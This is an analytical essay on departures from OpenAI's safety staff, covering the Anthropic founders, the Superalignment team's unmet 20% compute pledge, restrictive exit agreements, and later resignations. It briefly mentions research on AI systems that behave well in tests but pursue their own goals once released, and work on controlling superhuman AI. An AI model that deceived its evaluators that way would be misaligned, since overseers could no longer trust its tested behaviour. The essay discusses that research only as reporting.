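The clause has had an odd history since. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Altman, it approached Amodei about merging the two companies and becoming chief executive of both, according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone*. The idea did not get very far, but a merger with a safety-conscious rival was evidently not far-fetched, and a veto would have mattered that week if Microsoft still had one. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that tracked OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, counts the commitment as surviving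 with the rest of the charter. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that don't mention stepping aside, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, though the charter was still on its website in June. OpenAI has not openly withdrawn the old commitment, so it is hard to call this a revision, but I find it hard to believe that anyone there still plans around it.

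### How far to trust the notes

According to ope1's *The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself*, The New Yorker's reporters obtained more than 200 pages of private documents that Amodei had kept under the heading "My Experience with OpenAI". Notes from the time are usually better evidence than memories, and these were not meant for the public. But an employee who writes 200 pages about his employer has probably begun to build a case, and will record the incidents that fit it. Amodei also seems to have recalled the remark about eighty per cent later, rather than written it down in 2019.

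Amodei now has a commercial interest in people thinking badly of OpenAI. Hagey's Wall Street Journal report, *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI*, found that Anthropic's internal brand strategy presents the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, and that Amodei has likened those rivals to tobacco companies. In Bloomberg's *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), he says that it remains to be seen who will win in the market and "in the court of public opinion". That interest is a reason to be suspicious of the timing of the disclosure and the choice of pages, but a much weaker reason to doubt what he wrote while still at OpenAI, when he had no company to promote.

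A second incident resembles the first. According to the notes, some months after the Microsoft deal, Altman summoned Dario and Daniela Amodei and told them that a senior executive had told him they were plotting a coup. Daniela fetched the executive, who denied saying this, and Altman then denied having made the claim. Hvylya's *Shouting matches and power plays*, which summarises the Journal's reporting, describes nearly the same scene, but in that version Altman accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback, and the Amodeis began to shout. Altman told the New Yorker that his memory differed somewhat and that he had accused them only of "political behavior".

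Altman confirms that he accused them of something, and two publications agree on the rest, though they may have relied on the same people. The New Yorker's account is based on the notes and on one person briefed afterwards. The best independent witness would be the executive. In both incidents Altman flatly denies something that others in the room can check, so a reader who believes one account has some reason to believe the other.

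Official records can also be disputed. When OpenAI created its capped-profit arm, board member Holden Karnofsky objected that the deal undervalued the nonprofit. Notes from the time record him voting against it, but the minutes, which OpenAI gave the reporters, record an abstention. The company says several employees remember him abstaining. Karnofsky is Amodei's brother-in-law and now works at Anthropic (Fortune, 2025), so this evidence is also connected to Amodei's family.

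### Quarrels older than the deal

Amodei's conflict with parts of OpenAI's leadership began before the company had a product or a large corporate investor, so neither the Microsoft provision nor the turn to products can have started it. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, which summarises Hagey's report, dates his differences with Greg Brockman to 2016 and his loss of trust in parts of the leadership to 2017 and 2018. In one early dispute, the two disagreed about whether OpenAI might sell AGI to governments, including the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which Amodei found completely unacceptable. Brockman has since told the New Yorker that he wasn't serious about the idea. The company dropped it after several employees talked about quitting.

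Hagey also found rivalry. Amodei tried to minimize Brockman's influence over the language models, and he felt overlooked, for example when he was left out of a meeting with Barack Obama. Big Technology reported that some colleagues saw his emphasis on safety as a way to gain control of the company. Rivalry over status is a separate explanation from mission mismatch or a broken commitment, and it would have made Amodei more inclined to see both.

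Rivalry explains one person's exit better than a group's, but this group was close. Colleagues called Amodei's circle "the pandas", after his favourite animal, and people who trusted him would have had a reason to follow him whatever they thought about Microsoft. Nothing in the published accounts shows that Olah, Kaplan or Brown left because of the merger provision, or even that they knew about it in 2019.

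Amodei found the provision in June 2019 but did not leave until eighteen months later, after running GPT-3, the largest project in the company's history. People do put off leaving, as the top earners in Kim's study did after acquisitions, and GPT-3 was a good reason to stay. Still, if this one betrayal had made the job impossible, he would have left sooner. It seems more likely that Amodei learned from the incident to discount Altman's assurances, so he no longer thought it worth trying to settle later disagreements over releases and governance.

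### The founders' own turn to products

Reporters usually explain the split as a protest against commercialization. Fortune described the founders as worried, in part, that OpenAI was becoming too focused on commercial products at the expense of safety research. Some evidence supports this explanation. While still at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo contrasting "M" companies, which make goods for the market, with "P" companies, which make goods for the public. Anthropic initially planned to build leading language models, adopt safe practices that would pressure others to follow, and publish much of what it learned. For a time it tried to stay below 150 employees.

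Anthropic released the Claude chatbot in July 2023, and by July 2025 its sales were running at nearly $4.5 billion a year. It has taken $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google, in alliances like the one OpenAI made with Microsoft. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and an early investor, told Big Technology that he had expected "a very interesting research lab" and that Amodei had promised to run a very small company but did not. Amodei has conceded that Anthropic, too, struggles to balance safety against commercial pressure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*). An OpenAI spokesperson told Big Technology that OpenAI's decisions on partnerships, releases and funding had become standard across the industry, "including at Anthropic".

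This is strong evidence that the founders did not leave simply because they disliked products. It is weaker evidence against mismatch in general, because they may have meant what they told OpenAI in 2020 and then found that training large models costs more than donors and patient investors will pay. They had also never opposed building bigger models. Amodei says that GPT-2 and GPT-3 grew out of safety research, because a technique for training models on human feedback did not work on models as small as the first GPT. The remaining disagreement was over who should decide when a powerful model was safe to release, and whether they could trust Altman to keep their agreements. Founding a company settled both questions for the founders, but it did little to protect the people they recruited from a later mismatch.

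### Reading a polite farewell

The friendly announcement of December 2020 and the bitter notes can both be sincere. Amodei could have shared OpenAI's stated goal, been proud of GPT-3 and hoped for cooperation while thinking its chief executive was unfit to lead it. The notes contain the sentence "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself", which fits poorly with his confidence, in the farewell, that OpenAI would do great things. But he was about to raise money and hire in a small field where Altman was well connected, and a public quarrel would not have helped.

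A courteous exit is therefore almost no evidence that nothing went wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95 per cent of leavers who were not broken a promise part on good terms, and that 80 per cent of those who were do too. The likelihood ratio for a broken promise is then 0.84, so learning that an exit was courteous would lower a 50 per cent estimate only to about 46 per cent. The phrase "a different vision" deserves the same caution.

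Amodei's public account has become harsher. He spoke of a shared goal in 2020 and of untrustworthy leaders in 2025. His company became a serious competitor over the same years, so he had less to fear from speaking and more to gain. Outsiders can't separate those motives by listening to the interviews. They would learn much more from the full text of the 2019 agreements and the list of demands he gave Altman.

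## OpenAI's Superalignment team and the 20% computing pledge, 2023–2024

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team that would have four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Compute is computing power, which for an AI lab mostly means time on specialised chips. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, wrote the announcement and led the team.

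The research plan needed a great deal of computing. Leike told Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that the team wanted to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, make sure they could trust it, and then run it on a huge scale. He described this strategy as turning compute into alignment. With few chips, good researchers could still write papers but could not carry out the plan.

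### A promise that kept people

The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation traced the pledge to Altman's recruiting. In late 2022 a doctoral student at Berkeley co-wrote a paper on AI systems that might behave well in tests but pursue their own goals after release. Weeks later Altman emailed him that he was thinking of committing a billion dollars to the problem, perhaps as a prize for researchers around the world. The student had heard rumours that Altman was slippery, but the offer persuaded him, and he took leave to join OpenAI. By the spring of 2023 Altman had stopped talking about a prize and was arguing for a team inside the company. Leike told the magazine that the team was "a pretty effective retention tool".

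The student joined late, after OpenAI had been selling access to its models for more than two years. Mission mismatch explains his position poorly. He knew OpenAI was a commercial company and joined because of what its chief executive said about safety. The same goes for anyone who answered the July announcement, which ended by inviting people to apply. The team had about 20 people that summer, and Leike told Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that he expected to hire at least ten more by the end of the year.

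Leike's remark about retention also supports the mismatch explanation, because a company needs a retention tool only if people are thinking of leaving. Some of the existing safety staff were probably unhappy with OpenAI's direction before July 2023 and stayed because of the pledge. If so, a failure to deliver would have led several of them to resign at once, and an outsider would have had trouble telling whether their discontent was old or new.

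### What the team received

In the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported that the Superalignment team received far less than promised, through an ordinary budget that the company reassessed every quarter. He cited half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work. Researchers could also request "flex" compute, extra chips for projects that came up between budget meetings, but the leadership routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and the sources said that Mira Murati, by then chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. The team published one prominent paper, in December 2023, on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

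The sources disagreed about when the computing shortage began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then never came back to work once Altman returned. Sutskever had been the only team member with enough standing to win arguments over chips. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. If the shortage began with the board crisis, office politics could explain much of it without mission mismatch or a plan to deceive anyone. But if the team was short from the beginning, OpenAI was failing to meet its pledge while still using it to hire.

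Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker that it received between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's compute, a figure Fortune's sources did not give. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

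Some of the four may also have spoken to Fortune, so the two reports might represent anywhere from six to ten witnesses. All of them were close to the team, and Vantilborgh and colleagues found that people who are short of resources are quicker to conclude that their employer has cheated them. Still, the size of a computing budget is less open to interpretation than an employer's tone or intentions. OpenAI set these budgets every quarter, so its own records could show whether the sources are wrong. The company did not answer Kahn's request for comment.

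### The arithmetic of 20 per cent

Whether OpenAI fell short depends on what the 20 per cent was a share of and when it was due. In 2023, Leike told both Filan and Wiblin that "secured" computing covered everything the company could use at the time plus everything it had ordered, but not chips bought later.

One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or perhaps 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. These schedules can be compared by counting the work that 1 per cent of the July 2023 stock of chips can do in a year as one unit.

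| Schedule | Years 1 to 3, each | Year 4 | Four-year total | Due by mid-May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 80 | about 17 |
| 5% a year | 5 | 5 | 20 | about 4 |
| 1%, then the bulk | 1 | 17 | 20 | about 0.9 |
| 2%, then the bulk | 2 | 14 | 20 | about 1.7 |

The most generous schedule would provide four times as much computing as the others. Leike seems to have had something like it in mind. When Filan asked why the company had not promised 5 per cent or 80, Leike said the number had to be large enough to prove OpenAI was serious, but that a much larger one would make people ask whether the company could "actually realistically do this" while still training the best models. Few people would have had that worry about 5 per cent a year.

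Delay would have let OpenAI keep its promise with a smaller share of its computing. If its computing doubled every year after July 2023, it would begin the fourth year with 800 units, and the 17 it still owed would be about 2 per cent of that. But delay could also have been legitimate. Leike told Wiblin that none of the team's methods was ready to run at scale, and he expected to need the most computing once the automated researcher existed, which would be around mid-2026 by the timetable he gave Filan. A small first-year budget would have been consistent with his plan. It is harder to explain why the company kept refusing the team's requests for more.

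The New Yorker's figure also needs converting, because its sources gave a share of the company's compute, not of the July 2023 stock. If, hypothetically, OpenAI's compute had tripled from 100 units to 300 by the time they had in mind, 1 to 2 per cent of it would have been 3 to 6 units, or 3 to 6 per cent of the original stock. A team that seemed to be getting a tenth or less of what it was promised might then have been getting roughly what the 5-per-cent schedule required.

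But Leike's definition weakens that defence. If half of the 100 units were still on order in July 2023, only 50 were running. Tripling those gives 150 units, and 1 to 2 per cent of that is 1.5 to 3 units, so the team would have been short of even 5 per cent a year. OpenAI has not published the figures that would show which case is closer to the truth.

The reported shortfall therefore contradicts some readings of the pledge and not others:

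- It contradicts 20 per cent every year. For a 2 per cent share to equal 20 units, OpenAI's computing would have had to grow to ten times the July 2023 stock within a year.
- It may contradict 5 per cent a year. OpenAI would have met that schedule if its computing had grown to two and a half times the stock and the team's share was 2 per cent, or to five times if the share was 1 per cent.
- It does not contradict a schedule that leaves most of the computing to the fourth year, which runs until July 2027.

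Kahn's sources said the team's budget never came close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which avoids the question of which total to measure against. But that would also be true of a team receiving exactly 5 per cent.

### Who the computing was for

In the summary of the announcement, OpenAI dedicated the computing to "this effort", directly after introducing the new team. Later, it dedicated the computing to the problem of aligning superintelligence, called the team its "chief basic research bet" on that problem, and said that it expected many other teams to contribute. Leike told Wiblin that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", and that another group might spend much of it scaling up a method his researchers had developed. This wider reading helps OpenAI, and its strongest support comes from Leike, who later complained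 about the shortage. If other teams had used the rest of the 20 per cent on the same problem, OpenAI would have kept its pledge even if Leike's team got 1 per cent.

OpenAI later interpreted the pledge even more broadly. Five senators asked whether the company would honour it, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July 2024 that OpenAI had committed at least 20 per cent of the computing it had secured to AI safety over several years. He wrote that the company had always meant this for safety work across the company and was keeping the commitment. Altman posted the same thing the next day, referring to "safety efforts across the entire company", as quoted by NDTV.

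The 2023 wording does not allow OpenAI to count ordinary safety work towards the pledge. The company wrote then that the new team's work came in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and it promised the computing for a problem that this existing work did not address. Reinterpreting the pledge to include ordinary safety work therefore counts against the company.

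It is also unclear whether the broader category would reach 20 per cent. The best-known safety technique of the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Leike told Wiblin that this training used less than 2 per cent as much computing as GPT-3's main training run, and an even smaller share for GPT-4. Experiments, testing and monitoring would add to that, but Kwon and Altman gave no total.

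### Reneging or an honest misunderstanding

The account that bears most directly on OpenAI's intentions comes from The New Yorker, which reported that Leike complained to Murati about the computing and that she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. As Morrison and Robinson define it, incongruence requires two people to understand an obligation differently. Murati could have pointed to such a difference by telling Leike that he had misread the pledge, that the computing had gone to other teams, or that most of it would come in 2026. On this account, she accepted his understanding of the promise and told him that it would not happen, which is reneging even if OpenAI was unable to deliver.

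Her reported answer is also hard to square with Kwon's letter. OpenAI could hardly be keeping a commitment that its chief technology officer had dismissed as unrealistic, unless she and Kwon meant different commitments. But the account of the exchange probably comes from Leike or someone he told, and no document confirms it. She may also have called the promise "never realistic" only in hindsight. In July 2023 OpenAI was coping with the sudden popularity of ChatGPT, and executives could have made the promise in good faith and then found that customers were using up the chips.

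Leike and Sutskever are partly to blame for the pledge's vagueness, since they wrote the announcement without a schedule. Leike told Wiblin that he was confident of getting more computing if the team had a good plan for it. He also pointed out that OpenAI had made the commitment voluntarily. He evidently trusted the company's goodwill to settle what the announcement left unspecified.

Incongruence is plausible on the schedule, and OpenAI could still argue that the four years are not over. But the evidence on the substance favours a broken commitment. OpenAI advertised a large investment in one problem, invested little in the team working on it, refused the team's requests for more, and dissolved it after ten months. The pledge can't count as a revised commitment, because OpenAI never withdrew it. If the company had announced in early 2024 that 20 per cent was too much, Leike might still have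 resigned, but he could not have complained of a broken promise.

### The company's defence

Altman and Greg Brockman responded to Leike's resignation with a different approach to AI safety. They called for very close feedback, rigorous testing and careful consideration at every step, and wrote that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward". Kahn read this as a shift from theoretical work on controlling much more capable models to testing the ones the company was then building.

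This is a reasonable research strategy, and it differed less from Leike's than the quarrel suggests. Leike had told Filan that if his team did its job well, its methods should help to align GPT-5, and that this was how he would judge whether the work was useful. Some of the team's work also continued. OpenAI told the roughly 25 people still on the team that it was reassigning them, and *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) relayed a Bloomberg report from that day that the company would fold the team into its wider research. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a live update from the Musk trial in 2026, reports that the board member Zico Kolter testified that other teams were doing some of the research.

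The defence doesn't answer the charge of a broken promise, though. A company may be right to decide that an old promise was a poor use of chips, but it still made the promise. The defence works better as an explanation of why people left. Researchers who had joined to prepare for systems that did not yet exist had learned that their employer now preferred to test the ones it was about to sell. This mission mismatch would have pushed some of them out even if the team had received all the computing power it was promised.

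### Three resignations

Sutskever's departure is the weakest evidence about the pledge, because his failed attempt to remove the chief executive explains it well enough without either of the other explanations. He was a co-founder, so no one had joined OpenAI earlier, but he had not worked there for six months when he left. In his farewell he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, and that he was starting a project that was personally meaningful to him.

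Leike's case has elements of both. He came from DeepMind in early 2021, some months after OpenAI began selling access to its models, so he had some warning of what the company was becoming. He also understood the commercial pressure, telling Filan in 2023 that he most feared a situation in which a lab could earn a billion dollars a week by releasing a system that its experts were only fairly sure was safe. According to The New Yorker, sometime after GPT-4's release that year he emailed board members that OpenAI was going off the rails on its mission and putting revenue and capabilities research ahead of safety.

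In his resignation posts, he wrote that he and OpenAI's leaders had long disagreed about the company's "core priorities". He said that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", but he did not mention the 20 per cent pledge. Most of the statement fits the mismatch explanation, and on its own it would not suggest a broken promise.

But the dispute over priorities and the shortage of chips were closely connected, because a lab sets its priorities partly by deciding who gets computing power. The pledge had obliged OpenAI to give a share of it to the Superalignment team. Without the pledge, Leike would have been one of several managers who wanted more. He might still have left, but his complaint would have been weaker.

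Daniel Kokotajlo's reasons are closer to mismatch. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the company's opposition to SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of powerful models, was "in some sense" a betrayal of "the plan that we had as of 2022". He said the plan was for AI labs to evaluate long-term risks and make voluntary commitments about dangerous thresholds, which lawmakers would then use as a template. He believed in this plan and joined in 2022 on that premise, but he did not claim that OpenAI had promised him it would support any particular law. He also complained of a chilling effect on research about AGI's risks and of the communications and lobbying staff's growing influence over what people could publish. He had been thinking of leaving before the board crisis and regretted not having done so.

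### From thirty people to sixteen

Kokotajlo's count of the AGI safety staff, which fell from about 30 to about 16 during 2024, makes it possible to ask how surprising the departures were. He gave it in late August, so take the period as eight months and the number of exits as 14. If everyone has the same chance *p* of leaving in that time, and nobody's decision affects anyone else's, the probability of at least 14 exits is the sum, for every *k* from 14 to 30, of

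C(30, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(30 − *k*),

where C(30, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 30. A yearly rate *a* gives an eight-month chance of *p* = 1 − (1 − *a*)^(8/12). The rates come from the studies of ordinary firms and from SignalFire's retention data.

| Yearly attrition | Whose rate it is | Chance per person in eight months | Exits expected among 30 | Probability of 14 or more |
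|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | Kim's ordinary hires, first year | 8.2% | 2.5 | about 2.4 in 100 million |
| 18% | OpenAI's staff, as SignalFire's figure implies | 12.4% | 3.7 | about 4 in a million |
| 34% | Kim's acquired employees, first year | 24.2% | 7.3 | about 0.6% |

Ordinary attrition can't account for the fall. The attrition that follows an acquisition explains it far better, but on these assumptions only about one such team in 170 would have a loss this large. This result is less favourable to the mismatch explanation than the comparison with Kim's three-year figure, because this team lost nearly half its people in eight months. The yearly rate would have to be about 61 per cent for the expected number of exits to be 14.

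These probabilities are too small because the exits were not independent. The researchers worked together, followed the same two leaders and learned on the same day that their team no longer existed. If the 30 people had formed ten groups of three, with each group leaving or staying together, reaching 14 exits would have required five groups to leave. The probability would rise to about 7 per cent at the post-acquisition rate, and from 2.4 in 100 million to about 1 in 1,500 at the ordinary one. Real colleagues' decisions are less closely linked, but even weak links would make large losses much more common than the table suggests.

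The count also comes from a single critic, who was speaking from memory four months after he left. It seems roughly right, since Goldman names ten people who had gone, including Sutskever and Leike, and Kokotajlo and his former colleague William Saunders bring the total to twelve. But Kokotajlo said that some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work. If his count of remaining staff excluded others who had moved to unrelated work, fewer than 14 people quit. If the company had hired replacements, more than 14 did. Selection is also a problem, since journalists write about teams that have lost half their members and not about the many that haven't.

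The Superalignment team had about 20 people in July 2023 and about 25 when OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, so until then it had hired more people than it lost. Kokotajlo's group of 30 was somewhat wider, and he described the exodus as slow and steady, which doesn't quite fit. Still, the two counts together suggest that a large part of the loss came after the dissolution. OpenAI had been selling products for four years by then, so if people had left simply because they disliked working for a company with customers, more of them should have gone in 2023. They seem to have left when OpenAI dissolved the team they had joined.

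That still doesn't separate the two explanations. Dissolving a research team is an abrupt change of purpose, like an acquisition, and could drive people out of a lab that had kept its promises. The probabilities in the table make it very unlikely that nothing unusual was going on, but they can't give a likelihood ratio for a broken commitment, because nobody has measured how quickly a team leaves after its employer breaks a promise. Kokotajlo's remark that people were "individually giving up" also fits both explanations, since people can give up on a direction they dislike or on a promise they no longer expect anyone to keep.

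### What leavers could not say

If most of those who left had never complained of a broken promise, that would have counted for very little in OpenAI's favour before May 2024, because the company's exit terms discouraged criticism. The news site Vox reported those terms that month. By Kahn's account, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a separation agreement with a non-disparagement clause. It could take back their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, if they criticised the company or even admitted that the clause existed. People who refused to sign would also lose the equity. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan, who wrote to Altman that summer, noted that the restriction lasted for life.

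Some invented numbers illustrate the effect on the evidence. Suppose that, when free to speak, 70 in 100 leavers from a lab that broke its promise would say so, and 2 in 100 leavers from an honest lab would wrongly allege the same. A leaver from the lab that broke its promise is then 30/98, or about 0.31, times as likely to stay silent as one from the honest lab, so one silent leaver should lower a 50 per cent suspicion to about 23 per cent. If speaking could cost people most of their savings, and the two numbers fall to 5 and 1, the ratio becomes 95/99, or about 0.96, and the same silence lowers the suspicion only to about 49 per cent.

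Saunders resigned from the Superalignment team in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when asked why. In August he and Kokotajlo wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047 that OpenAI's objections to the bill did "not seem in good faith". His earlier silence was not evidence that he had been content at the company, though a reader at the time might have taken his resignation for an ordinary career move.

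The threat is also relevant to Kahn's report, whose sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their equity. So their anonymity is not a reason to think they had something to hide, but it prevents anyone from checking whether they had competing motives or had heard the same story from one another.

Altman said he had not known about the provision, was "genuinely embarrassed", and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Even if all of that is true, the threat could still have kept former staff quiet, because they had no way of knowing that the company would never act on it. Altman offered to fix the paperwork for anyone who asked him. In the July letter to the senators, OpenAI went further and promised not to enforce the agreements, except where the company and the former employee had each agreed not to disparage the other.

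The senators had also asked OpenAI to give up any other means of punishing critics, such as excluding them from the private sales in which staff could sell their shares. The company replied only that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Former employees who held shares they could not sell elsewhere still had a reason to be careful, so even after the summer of 2024 their silence is weaker evidence about OpenAI than it would be about a publicly traded company.

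## Leaving for a better fit: Schulman, Brundage and Campbell, 2024

Three people who left OpenAI in the second half of 2024 publicly explained why, and none of them cited a broken promise. John Schulman, a co-founder, left in August to do alignment research at Anthropic. Miles Brundage, who advised the company's leaders on preparing for AGI, left in October to work on AI policy outside the industry. Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who had worked closely with Brundage, left a few weeks after him. Mission mismatch should explain these departures if it explains any. OpenAI had by then promised not to enforce its old exit terms, so we can infer a little more from their mild statements than from the silence of people who left that spring.

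### What would have kept them

Outsiders often confuse three reasons for leaving on good terms. Some people want different work. Some want independence and would rather not work for any AI company, however well it behaves. Others distrust the leaders of the company they are leaving.

One way to tell these motives apart is to ask what would have made the person stay. Someone who wants different work would stay if the company offered it, while someone who wants independence would leave even an exemplary lab. Someone who distrusts the leaders might stay under new ones, but a bigger budget wouldn't help much. The person's next job is also a clue, since a researcher who joins a rival lab can't have wanted independence from labs. A move to a nonprofit fits either independence or distrust.

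Of these reasons for leaving, only distrust suggests a broken commitment, and only if something specific caused it. Wanting different work counts as mission mismatch if the company's purpose has moved away from the person's. Otherwise it is an ordinary career change.

| | Joined | What OpenAI sold then | Did the role still exist? | Next move | Breach named on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman | At the founding | Nothing | Yes, and he was due for a bigger one | Anthropic, then a startup | None; he denied a lack of support |
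| Brundage | 2018 | Nothing | OpenAI broke up his team as he left | Planned to start or join a nonprofit | None |
| Campbell | Mid-2021 | Access to its models | No, but she could apply for others | A break, with no job lined up | None |

### Schulman and the missing colleagues

According to NBC DFW, Schulman had worked only at OpenAI since finishing his doctorate in 2016, so he saw its entire shift to products from the inside. He was also one of the main developers of ChatGPT, so he is unlikely to have objected to products as such.

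In his farewell message, Schulman wrote that he wanted to deepen his "focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup*). He said he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research, since company leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area", and he called the decision a personal one.

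This is better evidence for OpenAI than a courteous exit, because Schulman could have avoided the subject. He raised it himself, three months after Jan Leike had complained in public about the Superalignment team's struggle for computing power. He was also well placed to know, because he had been about to take over Leike's job, according to The Decoder. As a co-founder he presumably held a large stake in the company, which is a reason to discount his praise a little. But both men may have been right. Schulman was describing the company's attitude to alignment research in the summer of 2024, and he did not say that Leike's team had received its 20 per cent in 2023. After Leike's complaint, OpenAI had good reason to treat his successor generously.

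Leading a team is not hands-on work, so the job Schulman was about to take may have been part of the problem. As a co-founder, though, he could probably have passed the management to someone else. OpenAI would have had more trouble providing the colleagues he wanted. He hoped to do research "alongside people deeply engaged with the topics I'm most interested in", and by August Leike was at Anthropic and about half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had gone. In Schneider's attraction-selection-attrition model, each such exit makes the organisation less attractive to similar people who remain.

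That makes it harder to separate departures that have an innocent explanation from those that don't. Some of Leike's researchers may have left because OpenAI had not delivered the computing power it promised. If so, and if Schulman then left because the people he wanted to work with were elsewhere, the broken promise contributed to his departure even though he sincerely reported no grievance of his own.

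Schulman left Anthropic after only five months to join a startup founded by Mira Murati, who had resigned as OpenAI's chief technology officer in September 2024. Goldman could not establish why Schulman left. He stayed so briefly that it is risky to read his earlier move as a verdict on either lab. But Murati had reportedly helped decide to refuse the Superalignment team's requests for chips, and Schulman would have been unlikely to work for her if he had thought that OpenAI's leaders cheated their safety researchers. His denial in August 2024 was therefore probably honest.

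### Brundage and the freedom to publish

Brundage had more reason than most to feel a mismatch. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he recalls staying up all night to write about the significance of OpenAI's founding when he heard of it in 2015. He joined in 2018, before the company had a for-profit arm. He writes that he was concerned when it created one the next year, because the nonprofit status was part of what had attracted him. He came round after looking into the details and finding that many colleagues had raised the same worry. He writes that it was ultimately a matter of culture.

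A premise on which Brundage was hired changed in 2019, and he stayed at OpenAI for another five years. He had taken comfort from colleagues who cared about the mission, but many of them had left by October 2024. OpenAI had also just raised $6.6 billion and was preparing to make its for-profit side dominant, though he did not list this among his reasons for leaving.

Brundage gave three reasons for leaving. The most specific was that he lacked the time and freedom to publish on everything he thought important. He said OpenAI had become so prominent, and people scrutinised what it published from so many angles, that getting research out was hard. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped to write several versions of the company's publication policy, but "for me the constraints have become too much". *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) paraphrases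 this as increasingly restrictive limits on what he could say. That is slightly stronger than what Brundage wrote, because he blamed the company's prominence and mentioned no new rule. Either way, he wanted the kind of freedom to publish that Stern's biologists accepted lower pay to have.

Brundage also wanted to be less biased. He wrote that people are right to question policy ideas from industry because of the financial conflicts of interest. He wanted independence from any lab, which no change at OpenAI could have given him. This isn't strictly mission mismatch, because the conflict of interest would exist even at a lab whose purpose had never changed.

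His remaining reason was that he had done much of what he set out to do, having told executives and the board what he thought the company needed to do and where the gaps were. A reader might suspect that they had stopped listening, since an expert on such a fast-moving technology would probably have more advice to give. Brundage did write that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, but he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and he said that whether they would be ready in time was a separate question.

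Meyer offered a more ordinary explanation. Brundage had once worked on safety testing and many questions of AI governance, but his job had narrowed to preparing for superhuman AGI. OpenAI had hired people with political experience, such as Anna Makanju and Chris Lehane, to run policy teams, and its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, was taking over the economic research team from Brundage's group. People in Silicon Valley call this "getting layered", and Meyer suggested that losing the economists might have been what finally led Brundage to leave. Brundage did not respond before the article appeared, so this is a guess. If it is right, the turn to products still played a part, because a company with customers and regulators needs lobbyists and economists as well as researchers. But many employees resent losing responsibilities, whatever their employer's mission.

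### Why he might have been polite

OpenAI's spokesperson was as warm as Brundage, saying the company was excited to learn from his work and follow its impact. Meyer noticed that Brundage had thanked Altman for comments on earlier drafts of the post. OpenAI had also offered Brundage funding, computing credits and early access to its models. He had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or appear to, but the pending offer gave him a reason to be tactful.

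He may also have had a more principled reason for his warm tone. If he believed that the company's leaders could still be persuaded, he would have wanted people who cared about safety to keep applying, and a bitter farewell would have discouraged them. He told readers that most people who could work at OpenAI should, partly because staff there made many decisions that regulation did not settle. He has since written more harshly about the company. None of this shows that he was concealing a broken promise, but it means he was about as likely to write warmly whether or not he knew of one.

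A farewell message can reveal little about why someone left. When Richard Ngo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI the following month, readers of his message disagreed about whether he was objecting to anything. He later explained that untrustworthy leadership had been a significant factor in his decision, while bad safety policies had not. Someone can therefore say clearly that they did not leave over policy and still seriously distrust the company's leadership.

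### The end of the AGI Readiness team

In the same post, Brundage announced that OpenAI was breaking up the AGI Readiness team. That team and Policy Research, which he had led before it, had started the company's external red teaming programme, in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave before its release. They had also led the work on OpenAI's first several system cards, which describe a model's risks. The economists moved under Chatterji, and the rest of the staff joined various other teams. Brundage was working with Joshua Achiam, the researcher who had come to accept commercial releases, to move some projects to a new Mission Alignment team.

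This partly supports the OpenAI researcher roon's claim that the company dissolves teams because of people more often than because of their function. The team lost its leader, and at least some of its work continued elsewhere. But Brundage did not explain whether OpenAI broke up the team because he was leaving or he left because he knew it would be broken up. Ending the AGI Readiness team may have been a bad decision, but neither he nor Campbell mentioned any promise to keep it, whereas OpenAI had made a public pledge to the Superalignment team.

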